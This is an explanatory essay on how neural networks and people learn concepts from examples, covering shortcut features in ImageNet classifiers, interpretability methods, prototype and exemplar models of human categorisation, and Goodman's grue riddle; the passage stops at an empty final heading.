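# Which concepts AI systems learn from typical training examples, and why

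## What does it mean for a trained system to have a concept?

In a working sense that fits psychology, philosophy and machine learning, a concept is whatever a system uses to group cases together and treat them alike, including cases it has not seen. Concept learning means acquiring a concept from a limited number of examples. A concept's extension is the set of all cases it applies to. A learner sees only a sample of the extension, most of it typical, and many concepts that agree on that sample classify other cases differently.

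Hummingbirds are a well-documented example. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, includes a class "hummingbird", and the better classifiers trained on it correctly label well over 80 percent of unseen test photographs across all classes. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found photographs of bird feeders with no hummingbird that four different classifiers labelled "hummingbird". Some of the photographs show bees on the feeder, and the classifiers still chose "hummingbird" even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The team kept only photographs on which all four classifiers agreed, so the finding shows that such errors exist and that different networks share them, but not how often they occur.

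The training photographs explain the error. A feeder is visible in 15 percent of the hummingbird pictures and part of one in another 15 percent, and hummingbird feeders appear in no other class. A network that treats a feeder as sufficient for the hummingbird label would still label those pictures correctly, along with test pictures of the same kind. Its test accuracy would therefore be high whether it had learned to pick out only hummingbirds or both hummingbirds and feeders. The team found 322 features of this sort in 233 classes, including graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus for koalas.

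Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in ordinary text, have a version of the same fault. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched a web-scale image collection for pictures in which three of these models would wrongly say they could see a given object. Across 380 kinds of object, they found more than 19,000 clusters of such pictures. In one cluster, a model reported a ptarmigan (a kind of grouse) on mountainsides where there was none. Many of the errors carried over to seven other models. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) also found that mainstream models are susceptible, to varying extents, to being misled by objects that usually occur together. However, *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that recent multimodal models mention very few absent objects when they describe pictures freely.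 The results are compatible, since a search through billions of pictures can turn up failures in a model that seldom errs on ordinary ones. The newer figures concern how often the fault appears, and they don't make a correct answer better evidence of what the model has learned.

### How training works

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, is a list of numbers. Each unit, or "neuron", computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed function to the result and passes it to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. The network's representation of a photograph is the pattern of activity that the photograph produces inside it, and the last layer turns this pattern into a probability for each class. A feature is a property of the input that the network can detect and use, such as a bird's long bill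 or a feeder in the background.

Training adjusts the weights to examples from a training distribution, which is a population of cases together with their frequencies. A loss function scores each error. A common choice is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label: the loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, which way a small change would lower the loss, and takes a small step that way:

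w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats over very many examples, and nothing in it defines a hummingbird. The label enters only through the loss, and any feature that lowers the loss can gain weight, wherever it is in the picture. Freiesleben (2023) notes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that the loss determines the best possible prediction only for inputs that have some probability of occurring in the distribution. For other inputs, the prediction depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one concept over another that fits the same examples.

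Large systems are usually trained in stages. Pretraining uses a broad body of data and a general task. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes this task for language models as estimating the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the tokens before it, over a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as prompts paired with good replies.

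The bird feeder example shows why the stages of training matter. ImageNet also has a much larger version in which "bird feeder" is its own class, so pretraining on that version rewards a network for telling feeders from birds. Neuhaus and colleagues measured how well the probability a network gave to a class separated real members from pictures that contained only a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in training but is not what people meant by the category. A score of 1 means perfect separation. Across 100 classes, the networks they list that had trained only on the 1,000-class version scored between 0.63 and 0.88. One network trained on the larger version scored 0.931, and 0.917 after fine-tuning on the smaller one. Training on broader examples weakened the shortcuts but did not remove them, and fine-tuning reversed little of the improvement.

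### Concept, conception and reference

People use the word "concept" for at least three different things, and the feeder case looks different under each. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, separates them. The first is the mental representation a person uses each time she thinks about birds. The second is the body of information she uses to sort birds from other things and to make inferences about them, including prototypes, remembered exemplars and theoretical knowledge. Shea, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, calls this a conception. The third is what the representation refers to, in this case birds. Shea keeps the word "concept" for the representation, because experiments found no single body of information that people use every time they think about a category.

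In the classifier, the representation is the pattern of activity that leads to the output "hummingbird". The conception is the set of features that produce this pattern, including the feeder. It is harder to say what the pattern refers to.

Shea argues that a system can misapply a representation, so the way it sorts things does not settle what the representation refers to. Someone who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles will apply the word to a sore thigh. If her sorting fixed the reference, her word would refer to some wider ailment, and she would be right. The natural description, which the philosopher Tyler Burge defended, is that she is thinking about arthritis, an inflammation of the joints, and is wrong about it. Views of this kind are called externalist because they hold that facts outside the thinker help to fix what her concepts refer to. In Hilary Putnam's example, two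 people alike in every internal respect could refer to different substances by "water" if the rivers around one contained H2O and those around the other contained something else. Rey (1998), in *Concepts*, mentions dealings with the substance and deference to experts as the relevant outside facts. He also describes a compromise, the two-factor theory, in which an internal component explains a person's psychology and an external one determines what the concept applies to.

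Either the classifier has a representation of hummingbirds and a poor conception of them, in which case the feeder photographs are mistakes, or it has a representation of hummingbirds-or-feeders and makes no mistake at all. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between these descriptions the disjunction problem. A common response is that a state represents what it is supposed to respond to, and that a history of selection, which Millière and Buckner take to include a network's training, determines what that is. This is of limited help here, because training favoured the state for lowering the loss on photographs labelled "hummingbird", and in a good share of those photographs the feeder helped. Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions may assign the function in some artificial systems. That is probably the most usable standard for a classifier whose labels people chose,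 though it comes from those people.

The question takes another form for language models because they learn from words that already refer to things. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that a model's words can inherit their reference from the human community that produced the text, much as a person can refer to someone she knows almost nothing about. But on Saul Kripke's original account, inheriting a name requires an intention to use it as others do, and it is unclear whether a model has intentions. Some philosophers reply that the intention isn't needed.

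Experiments can establish which cases a network groups together, and which features it uses to group them, without resolving this dispute. But judging whether an odd grouping is an error requires a standard from outside the network's behaviour.

### Behaviour, decoding and intervention

Researchers gather evidence about a network's concepts in three ways, and the hummingbird study happens to contain all of them.

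The most direct evidence is behaviour on cases unlike the training set. A photograph of a feeder alone can test whether a network picks out only hummingbirds or also responds to feeders, which ordinary test photographs cannot. If the network consistently labels the feeder a hummingbird, it does not pick out hummingbirds alone. Success is weaker evidence, because a system may pass when similar items were in its training data or when the test has a shortcut of its own. Millière and Buckner add that failures can also mislead, when something unrelated to the ability interferes. Behaviour is also a poor guide to the system's conception of a thing. Augustin and colleagues found that pictures of beads led a model to report a leopard. They suggest that beads with a leopard pattern may explain the error, but the beads in the pictures were not of that kind, and the cause is unconfirmed.

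Decoding means looking for the concept in the network's representation. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the network's internal activity. If a probe can use a language model's activity to classify the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, on sentences that weren't in the probe's training data, then the activity contains that information. Neuhaus and colleagues decoded without choosing the property in advance. They took the activity just before the output, weighted it by its contribution to the score for "hummingbird", and computed the directions along which the hummingbird training pictures differed most. The pictures that scored highest on one of these directions were of feeders.

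Responding to the right cases is not enough, however, because a state may also respond to many other things. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, searched a vision network for a direction tied to Brazil and found one that responded to Brazilian scenes, but the ImageNet photographs it responded to most strongly were of lamps. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a very long list, in the hope that each direction stands for one property. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note a continuing debate over whether the directions found this way are really the network's own, since some turn out to be statistical artefacts. Even a clean decoding result is only a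 correlation, since a network can carry information that it never uses.

Intervention addresses that last gap. A researcher changes the representation, leaves the input alone, and observes the output. Stevens and colleagues gave a network a photograph of a blue jay, found a direction that responded to blue feathers, and weakened it. The prediction changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. The original prediction therefore depended partly on blue plumage, which makes blue plumage part of the network's conception of a blue jay. This doesn't show that the direction is the network's concept of a blue jay. The evidence also comes mostly from chosen examples, and finding the directions still takes manual exploration.

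A class score in these networks is a sum of contributions, one for each direction, plus a constant. In the feeder study, Neuhaus and colleagues changed only the positive contributions from shortcut directions, setting them to zero. In the network where they had found the directions, the separation score over the 100 classes rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while ordinary test accuracy fell from 57.4 to 56.8 percent. The shortcuts had therefore been causing some false answers and some correct ones. In the cropped test photographs for "puck", for example, the puck is often out of view, so a shortcut can help the network answer correctly. The separation score stayed well below 1, which suggests that the network also relied on shortcuts through other directions.

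The best-known case in a language model combines these kinds of evidence. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a direction in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. Only that bridge produced the highest values, and similar bridges produced weaker responses. When the researchers amplified the direction, the model steered every conversation to the bridge, and named the bridge when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

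Intervening on a model's activity is not enough to distinguish a mistake from a correct report of something odd. Millière and Buckner propose a further test for cases where there is already a standard of correctness. Suppose a sentence has a singular subject, and a model continues it with a plural verb. If a probe reads "plural" from the model's activity at that moment, and shifting the activity towards "singular" corrects the verb, there is reason to think the model had misrepresented the subject. The standard in this example is grammar, whereas for the feeder it would have to be the intended meaning of the label.

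### How much should a concept be able to do?

All of this evidence concerns sorting, but many philosophers and psychologists also require that a concept combine freely with others. Gareth Evans gave this requirement its standard form, the generality constraint. Someone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji, and that a loves b for any individuals a and b she has concepts of. Shea also includes recombination in his definition of a concept. Researchers who work with animals often use the word more loosely. They usually ask whether an animal's behaviour generalises at the level of a category, or whether the animal can learn an abstract relation such as same and different.

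Work on networks has mostly adopted the looser use. Freiesleben counts part of a network as representing a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept and if removing or altering it changes how the concept affects the network's predictions. He mentions combination as another role that concepts play but sets it aside. The experiments with feeders, blue feathers and the bridge all test the weaker requirement. An image classifier with a fixed list of labels could hardly meet the stronger one, since it can't combine "hummingbird" with anything else, but we can still ask which photographs it will call a hummingbird. Borrowing tests from animal research carries some risk, though. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk that has not been peer reviewed, argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence,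 so a test that is informative about an infant may be less so about a model.

Other experiments do test recombination, mainly in language. Researchers might train a network on artificial sentences in which a certain word occurs only as a subject, then test it on sentences where that word is an object. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers, the type of network behind current language models, were nearly perfect when familiar words filled familiar structures. They failed almost completely when the structure itself was new, for instance when phrases were nested more deeply than in training. Later work traced part of that failure to quirks in the format of the benchmark's answers, and performance improved considerably once those were removed. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages. It matched human accuracy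 on new instructions and made some of the same mistakes as people. Critics found that it still failed on trivial variations, such as having to repeat an action more times than it had in training.

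## How do people form a category from examples?

Psychologists who study category learning ask what a person stores after seeing some examples, and how she uses it to judge a new case. In the terms of the previous section, they study conceptions. The four main proposals are that she stores a definition, a prototype, a set of remembered examples, or a small theory of why the members belong together. Typical cases do little to decide between these, since a robin counts as a bird under all four. Unusual members and the order in which people learn provide more useful evidence.

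### Definitions

On the oldest view, which goes back to Plato and Aristotle, the learner stores a set of conditions that every member of the category meets and nothing else does. She checks a new case against these conditions, and anything that meets them all is a full member. Smith and Medin (1981) call this set a summary representation, which applies to every possible case and need not match any particular one. It saves memory because one description of birds replaces separate descriptions of robins, chickens and a pet canary.

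Early cognitive psychologists designed their experiments on the assumption that a rule defines each category. The entry on categorization in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how Jerome Bruner's group, and many after it, made up categories from rules such as "all red triangles" and measured how quickly people discovered the rule. People do learn such categories, so the assumption is right for some categories.

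Definitions account poorly for how people use everyday categories. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that games have no defining conditions, only overlapping resemblances. In *Natural categories*, 30 students judged 540 pairs of an item and a category, in two sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed about moderately typical items, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. Perhaps furniture has a definition that the students only partly knew, but then something else was guiding their answers.

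### Typicality and family resemblance

In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how people judge degrees of category membership. She gave 209 students lists of 50 to 60 items for each of ten categories, including fruit, birds and vehicles. The students rated each item from 1, a very good example of the category, to 7, a very poor example or not a member. When she split the students randomly into two halves, the average ratings of the halves correlated at 0.97 or higher. The students agreed most on the best examples, and in nine of the ten categories, 95 percent of them gave the top item a 1.

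Besides influencing ratings, typicality makes people quicker to confirm that an item belongs to its category and more willing to generalise from it. For example, people who hear that robins have more potassium in their blood than humans are more willing to conclude that all birds do than people who hear the same about penguins. In another of Rosch's experiments, people heard a category name two seconds before they saw a pair of items. The effect of the name on their responses to identical pairs depended on how typical the item was. She had found the same with colours, where the name sped up responses to good examples and slowed responses to poor ones. This suggests that the name brings to mind something closer to the typical members.

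These results alone do not refute the view that categories have definitions. Triangles have a clear definition, yet people also rate equilateral triangles as more typical than triangles with three unequal sides, and some insist that the unequal ones aren't "real" triangles.

The features of category members are harder for the definition view to explain. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, took 20 items from each of six categories and had 400 students list attributes, with a minute and a half for each item. An attribute's score, n, was the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family resemblance was the sum of the scores of its attributes:

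R(item) = Σ n(a), over all attributes a of the item

An item has a high R if it has many attributes that other members also have. Ranking the items by R gave nearly the same order as ranking them by typicality, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. In four categories only one attribute held for all 20 items, and in the other two none did. Even the shared attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, were often no use as definitions.

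Rosch and Mervis also suggest that people feel so sure a definition exists because they picture only the most typical examples, which have a lot in common. The five most typical fruits (orange, apple, banana, peach and pear) shared 16 attributes, while the five least typical, which included coconut, tomato and olive, shared none.

With real categories, we can't tell whether shared attributes cause typicality, because people learned the categories long ago. Rosch and Mervis therefore also made artificial categories out of letter strings. Strings that overlapped more with their own category and less with the other category tended to be easier to learn and faster to identify, and people rated them as more typical.

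### Storing an average

Rosch said explicitly that her findings were not a model of how people process categories. The prototype view turns them into one. The learner stores a summary of the category, usually the average of the features she has seen, and judges a new case by how close it is to that average. To write this down, let x be the new case and m the average, each a list of feature values:

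distance(x, m) = Σ wₖ · |xₖ − mₖ|

similarity(x, m) = e^(−c · distance(x, m))

Here wₖ is the attention the learner pays to feature k, and the weights add up to 1. The sensitivity c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With two categories, A and B, the probability that she answers A is

Pr(A) = similarity(x, m_A) / [similarity(x, m_A) + similarity(x, m_B)]

A 1968 experiment by Michael Posner and Steven Keele seemed to show that people average the examples they see. Posner and Keele drew a pattern of dots, moved each dot at random to make distorted copies, and trained people on the copies alone. People later classified the original, which they had never seen, better than new distortions and almost as well as the copies they had trained on.

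*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1977 experiment by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth that separates classification from memory more sharply. People sorted 132 cards about fictional individuals into members of one club, members of another, and members of neither. They were best at classifying the prototypes, including those missing from the training cards. Among cards that differed from a prototype by one feature, people were better at recognising cards they had seen ten times than cards they had seen once, but they classified both equally well.

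However, the best example of a category can differ from the average one. Robins are very typical birds, but they are not average birds. The best examples of "things to take from one's home in case of a fire" are the most valuable and irreplaceable things, and averaging past examples would not find them.

### Storing the examples

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people store the individual examples and compute no average at all. Robert Nosofsky later generalised their model. A new case is compared with every stored member, using the same similarity as before, and the learner adds the results up:

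Pr(A) = Σ similarity(x, j), over members j of A, divided by Σ similarity(x, j), over members j of A and B together

This also explains the dot-pattern results. An unseen original is similar to many stored distortions, so its total similarity to the category is high even though no one has stored it. The advantage of unseen prototypes therefore doesn't show that people store prototypes.

To separate the two views, Medin and Schaffer compared two items in the same category. One was closer to the category's average, but the other closely resembled more members of its own category and fewer of the other category. The items were figures with four features, each with two values, written here as 1 or 0. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. However the learner weights the features, 1110 is at least as close as 1010 to the typical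 A item, 1111. But 1010 differs by one feature from two other members of A and none of B, while 1110 differs by one feature from one other member of A and two of B. MacLellan and colleagues report that people were more accurate on 1010, as the exemplar view predicts.

### One exception, two answers

The difference is clearest when a category contains an exception. *Prototypes in the Mist* (Smith and Minda, 1998) used two categories of six-letter nonsense words. Each position had two possible letters, so each word can again be written as a string of zeros and ones. The prototypes were 000000 and 111111. Each category contained its prototype, five words that differed from it by one letter, and one exception that differed from the *other* prototype by one letter. In one set of words, the prototypes were "gafuzi" and "wysero", and the exception in the first category was "wysezo", or 111101.

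The table gives the number of letters on which each word differs from that exception.

| First category | Mismatches with 111101 | Second category | Mismatches with 111101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000000 | 5 | 111111 | 1 |
| 100000 | 4 | 011111 | 2 |
| 010000 | 4 | 101111 | 2 |
| 001000 | 4 | 110111 | 2 |
| 000010 | 6 | 111011 | 2 |
| 000001 | 4 | 111110 | 2 |
| 111101 | 0 | 000100 | 4 |

If the learner attends equally to all six letters, each mismatch multiplies similarity by the same number, s = e^(−c/6), which lies between 0 and 1. The word being classified has five mismatches with the first category's prototype and one with the second's, so the prototype rule gives the first category a probability of s⁵ / (s⁵ + s). This is always below one half, and at s = 0.3 it is 0.008. Using the exact averages of the seven words in each category instead of the prototypes raises that value only to 0.11.

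Changing the attention weights doesn't help either. The exception shares its fifth letter with the first prototype, so a learner who attended mainly to that letter would get the exception right. But 000010 is also in the first category and differs from the exception on every letter, so she would get that word wrong. No set of weights classifies both correctly. Psychologists call such categories "not linearly separable", because no weighted sum of the features sorts all the members.

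For the exemplar rule, adding up the columns gives these totals:

First category: 1 + 4s⁴ + s⁵ + s⁶

Second category: s + 5s² + s⁴

At s = 0.3 the totals are 1.036 and 0.758, so the probability of the right answer is 0.58. At s = 0.1 they are 1.000 and 0.150, and the probability is 0.87. Once s exceeds about 0.37, the exemplar rule also puts the exception in the wrong category.

Nearly all of the first total comes from the 1 for the exception's match with its own stored copy. If the learner had never seen 111101, the exemplar rule at s = 0.3 would give the first category a probability of about 0.04. The rule classifies this exception correctly because a copy of it is stored, without identifying anything it shares with the rest of its category.

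### From prototypes to exceptions

Smith and Minda studied which rule people follow at different points in learning. In their second experiment, 16 students learned the categories above over 560 trials and were told after each answer whether it was right. Each word appeared once in every block of 14 trials. Smith and Minda fitted both models to each student's answers in segments of 56 trials. Their prototype model was simpler than the exponential version above. In it, similarity was the share of attention that fell on matching letters, so if a student attended equally to every letter, the exception's similarity to its own prototype would be 1/6. Both models also allowed for guessing.

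The students improved quickly on the prototypes, but for more than 200 trials they did not improve at all on the exceptions. By then they had seen each exception 16 times and had heard the right answer every time. They put the exceptions in the wrong category about as reliably as they put ordinary words in the right one. Later they learned the exceptions too.

Accordingly, the prototype model fit better early in training and the exemplar model fit better late. Smith and Minda measured a model's error as the sum of squared differences between its predictions and a student's answers. In the first 168 trials, the average error was 0.47 for the prototype model and 0.56 for the exemplar model. In the last 168, it was 0.65 for the prototype model and 0.30 for the exemplar model. The fitted sensitivity c also rose during training and ended at 13.5. With equal attention, this corresponds to s of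 about 0.11, close to the lower value in the worked example, so by the end each word was quite distinct from its neighbours.

Other work found a similar order. *Distributional Expectations and the Induction of Category Structure* (Flannagan, Fried and Holyoak, 1986) varied how the members of a category were spread out. People learned faster when the members clustered around one centre than when they formed several clusters, and at first they responded to several clusters as if there were only one. *Stages of Category Learning in Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) and Humans (Homo sapiens)* (Smith, Chapman and Redford, 2010) also credits Blair and Homa (2001) with distinguishing an early stage of abstraction from a later one that handles exceptional members.

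The prototype model's early advantage depends on the categories. When Smith and Minda used categories that were hard to tell apart and contained only four four-letter words each, the prototype model never had an advantage. They point out that many earlier successes of exemplar models came from such categories. Drawings of bugs showed the same contrast between large and small categories, although the exemplar model's late advantage in the large categories fell just short of statistical significance.

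The order of learning is well supported, but it is less clear that people store an average during the early stage. Smith and Minda found no setting of their exemplar model that could match the early answers. Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 2002 that the model lacked a way to make responses more consistent, which can be added by raising each category's total to a power γ before dividing. At s = 0.5, the plain exemplar rule gives a probability of 0.84 for the right answer on the prototype 000000 and 0.42 on the exception. With γ = 3 these become 0.99 and 0.27, which roughly matches the early pattern of good performance on prototypes and consistently wrong answers on exceptions. A learner who stored only examples could therefore behave this way if she didn't yet tell similar words apart very well.

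### Storing clusters

In clustering models, a learner can store several averages for one category, each covering a group of similar members, rather than a single average or every example. A well-known clustering model is SUSTAIN, which Bradley Love, Medin and Todd Gureckis published in 2004. It starts with one cluster and adds another when the existing ones lead to a wrong answer. A cluster works like a prototype when it has many members and like a stored example when it has only one. To learn the words Smith and Minda used, a model of this kind could use one cluster for the six ordinary members of a category and another for the exception.

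MacLellan and colleagues tested a related idea with Cobweb, a program that arranges examples in a tree. Single examples are at the tips of the tree, and the branching points above them summarise larger and larger groups. Cobweb uses both to make predictions. When it was trained on Smith and Minda's words, it misclassified the exceptions at first, hardly improved on them for several segments, and then learned them.

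The result depends on a setting, α, which controls how strongly the program assumes that all feature values are equally likely before it has seen many examples. The shift appeared when α was 2, but when α was below 0.6, the program classified the exceptions correctly from the first segment. The team tried several values and picked one that produced the effect, so the simulation shows that one mechanism can produce the shift, but not that people use it. Bayesian models, which weigh many possible extensions of a category at once, offer another account.

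### Storing a theory

All the formulas above need a list of features, which the experimenter supplies. Outside the laboratory, the learner has to find the features herself. A child learning to read may first see an "M" as several lines, and later as a single shape. The learner must also decide which features matter. Birds have eyes and skin as reliably as they have wings and beaks, but only wings and beaks seem to make something a bird. One explanation is that these features distinguish birds from other animals.

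Gregory Murphy and Medin gave a broader explanation in 1985, in which learners store beliefs about causes and functions that explain why a category's features go together. For example, wings matter to being a bird because they make flight possible. On this view, learners judge a new case by whether membership in the category would explain what they see, so a rare or hidden feature can count for a lot.

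The best-known evidence that people categorize by more than appearance comes from Frank Keil's 1989 experiments. He told children about a skunk that came to look and behave like a cat. Shea's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that children reliably say it is still a skunk. A prototype or exemplar rule that compares appearances would classify it as a cat. The children seem to assume that some hidden property makes an animal a skunk and normally causes its looks, so changing its looks doesn't change what kind of animal it is. Older children in Keil's studies were firmer about this than the youngest, which suggests that the assumption grows stronger with age or knowledge.

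The theory view has no agreed formula, and it's hard to say in advance how much a given belief should count. Smith and Minda's students learned to sort "gafuzi" from "wysero", where there was nothing to explain, so people can learn some categories without a theory.

According to Shea, most researchers now accept that prototypes, exemplars and theories all have a role, even for a single category. Someone might recognise a skunk at night by its stripe, and use her knowledge of animals to judge whether its young will be skunks too.

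### Do prototypes combine?

Philosophers have objected that prototypes can't be concepts because they don't combine as concepts do. Anyone who has the concepts of a pet and of a fish can understand "pet fish" without further teaching. A goldfish is an excellent example of a pet fish, but it isn't especially close to a typical pet, such as a dog, or a typical fish, such as a trout. The prototype for pet fish therefore doesn't follow from the prototypes for pet and fish. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore concluded that concepts are not prototypes, since explaining how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts requires concepts that combine.

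Some psychologists, including James Hampton, reply that people do combine prototypes, by merging the attributes of both, dropping those that conflict, and adding what they know about the world. This plausibly explains many combinations, but part of the objection still holds, because the knowledge that pet fish live in bowls comes from neither prototype.

Shea's distinction between a concept and a conception suggests a different reply. The references of PET and FISH combine simply, since a pet fish is anything that is both a pet and a fish. Prototypes belong to the conceptions, which need not combine by the same rule. This reply would not satisfy anyone who wants a single account of concepts and conceptions, but Rosch's experiments measured only sorting and the judgements that go with it.

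### Can learning produce a new concept?

Fodor also argued that learning from examples cannot produce a genuinely new concept. In an experiment like Bruner's, a learner guesses a rule, tests it against the next few examples, and keeps or replaces it. To guess "red triangles" she must already have the concepts of redness and triangles. If all concept learning works this way, it can only combine concepts the learner already has, and the simplest concepts must come from somewhere else. Fodor also held that most everyday concepts have no definition in simpler terms, so for a long time he accepted that a great many of them are innate.

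Most replies reject the premise that all concept learning consists of testing hypotheses. Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis argue that a learner can first create a new mental symbol, which then gets its content from its connection to the world. Suppose a child sees a porcupine for the first time. She stores what it looks like, assumes that a hidden property makes it the kind of animal it is, as the children in Keil's experiments did, and creates a symbol for that kind. The symbol refers to porcupines because they reliably activate it, so she doesn't have to guess a definition of "porcupine".

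Susan Carey bases her answer on research into how children learn numbers. Children first recite "one, two, three, four" as a list of words with little meaning. They then learn what the first few words mean, one at a time. Eventually they notice that each step along the list goes with adding one more object, which gives all the later words a meaning. On Carey's account, children can then think about numbers they could not represent before. Fodor's defenders reply that children could notice this pattern only if they already had some idea of "one more", and the dispute continues.

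Neural networks make Fodor's premise that learning means testing hypotheses look less secure, because it does not obviously apply to gradient descent, which involves no stated hypothesis. A defender of Fodor could answer that a network's design already fixes every function its weights could compute, and that training only selects one of them.

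## Why do the same examples fit more than one concept?

Whatever a learner stores, it has to classify cases it has not seen, and the examples it has seen do not determine how. Suppose there are N possible cases. A concept's extension, the set of cases it covers, either includes or excludes each one, so there are 2^N possible extensions. Each new labelled example settles one case and rules out half of the remaining extensions. After n different examples, 2^(N−n) extensions still fit.

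Of all the possible extensions that fit the examples, exactly half include any given case the learner hasn't seen. Each extension that includes the case can be paired with one that differs only in excluding it, and both fit the examples because the case isn't among them. Fit alone therefore gives the learner no reason to include the case rather than exclude it, however many other cases it has seen.

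The computer scientist Kevin Murphy illustrates this in *Bayesian concept learning cont'd* with two yes-or-no inputs. The inputs allow four cases, so there are 16 possible extensions, or sets of cases that a concept could cover. One labelled example leaves eight of them. For the whole numbers from 1 to 100, there are 2^100 possible extensions, and four labelled examples still leave 2^96.

A network's design can rule out some of the concepts that fit its training examples. Pavel, Gluck and Henkle, in *Constraints on Adaptive Networks for Modeling Human Generalization*, asked 78 people to learn a made-up diagnosis from four symptoms. People trained on eight of the 16 possible combinations, which left 256 ways to classify the other eight. The team calculated that the smallest two-layer network able to learn the training cases had 18 possible solutions, which classified the new cases in eight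 different ways. Of the 39 people who learned the task, 15 answered as if they checked only whether the last two symptoms matched. People used only three of the network's eight ways of classifying the new cases, about as many as chance would produce. Limiting the network's size ruled out most of the options but did not make its answers more like people's.

### Green and grue

It is tempting to say that a learner should choose the simplest concept that fits. Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" shows why this is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets the argument out with emeralds. Let t be some future time, and define a new word:

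x is grue if someone examines x before t and it is green, or no one examines x before t and it is blue.

Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after t.

Goodman argued that whether "grue" or "green" has to be defined in terms of a time depends on which words a speaker starts with. He was answering the obvious objection that only "grue" is defined that way. His reply uses a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before time t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen".

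The same symmetry arises in the encoding of a new network's input, even though the network has no words. Suppose it receives two numbers for each stone, one for colour and one for date. An engineer could replace the colour number with a number for grue, and the two numbers together would still give the same information.

| Stone | Green? | First examined after t? | Grue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, examined before t | 1 | 0 | 1 |
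| Blue, examined before t | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green, first examined after t | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue, first examined after t | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the training stones are all like those in the first two rows, labelled "yes" if green and "no" if blue. A learner that prefers to rely on a single input will later accept green stones if it receives the "Green?" column, and blue stones if it receives the "Grue?" column. Both versions trained on the same stones and follow the simplest rule available to them. A preference for simple concepts therefore doesn't determine which concept a learner will learn unless its inputs are also specified.

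Goodman's answer was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none. When two conflicting hypotheses have equally good records, the one whose words are better entrenched overrides the other. He offered this as a description of how people choose, and did not claim that it proves them right. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that entrenchment does not adequately solve the riddle.

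Entrenchment clearly fails to explain how a learner with no prior vocabulary generalises, because a network that starts from random weights has no past predictions. It is more plausible for a language model, which learns from text in which "green" is common and "grue" is rare outside philosophy. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning* (2023) deliberately uses human vocabulary. Its model expresses every candidate concept in ordinary language, even for problems that don't involve language, partly because this steers it towards natural generalisations. But the model gets that vocabulary from people, and this approach doesn't explain how they came to prefer "green".

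### Natural kinds and natural properties

W. V. Quine argued in a 1969 essay on natural kinds that "green" supports predictions because green things form a kind, and that kinds depend on similarity, which he took to be more basic than words. A learner must start with some standard of similarity, or no experience would count as a repetition of an earlier one. Quine thought natural selection explains why the human standard works as well as it does, since animals that grouped things badly made worse predictions and left fewer offspring.

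Quine's standard of similarity suits a new network better than entrenchment does, because the network's input encoding and connections make some pictures produce more similar activity than others even before training. His explanation of why the standard works applies less well to networks. Engineers keep the designs that score highest on ordinary test pictures, which does not favour a design that learns "hummingbird" over one that learns "hummingbird or feeder".

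David Lewis argued in 1983 that the difference lies in the world, not in the learner. On his account, a few properties are perfectly natural, meaning that things which share them really do resemble one another. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how simply they can be defined from the perfectly natural ones. On this view, green is more natural than grue whatever language a speaker grew up with, which breaks Goodman's symmetry between the two.

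But even if Lewis is right, a network won't learn a property just because it is natural. If a natural property and an unnatural one lower the loss equally, the network will tend to learn the natural one only if something in its design or training favours it. "Hummingbird" is presumably more natural than "hummingbird or feeder", but ImageNet classifiers still learned to respond to feeders as well as hummingbirds.

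### The size principle

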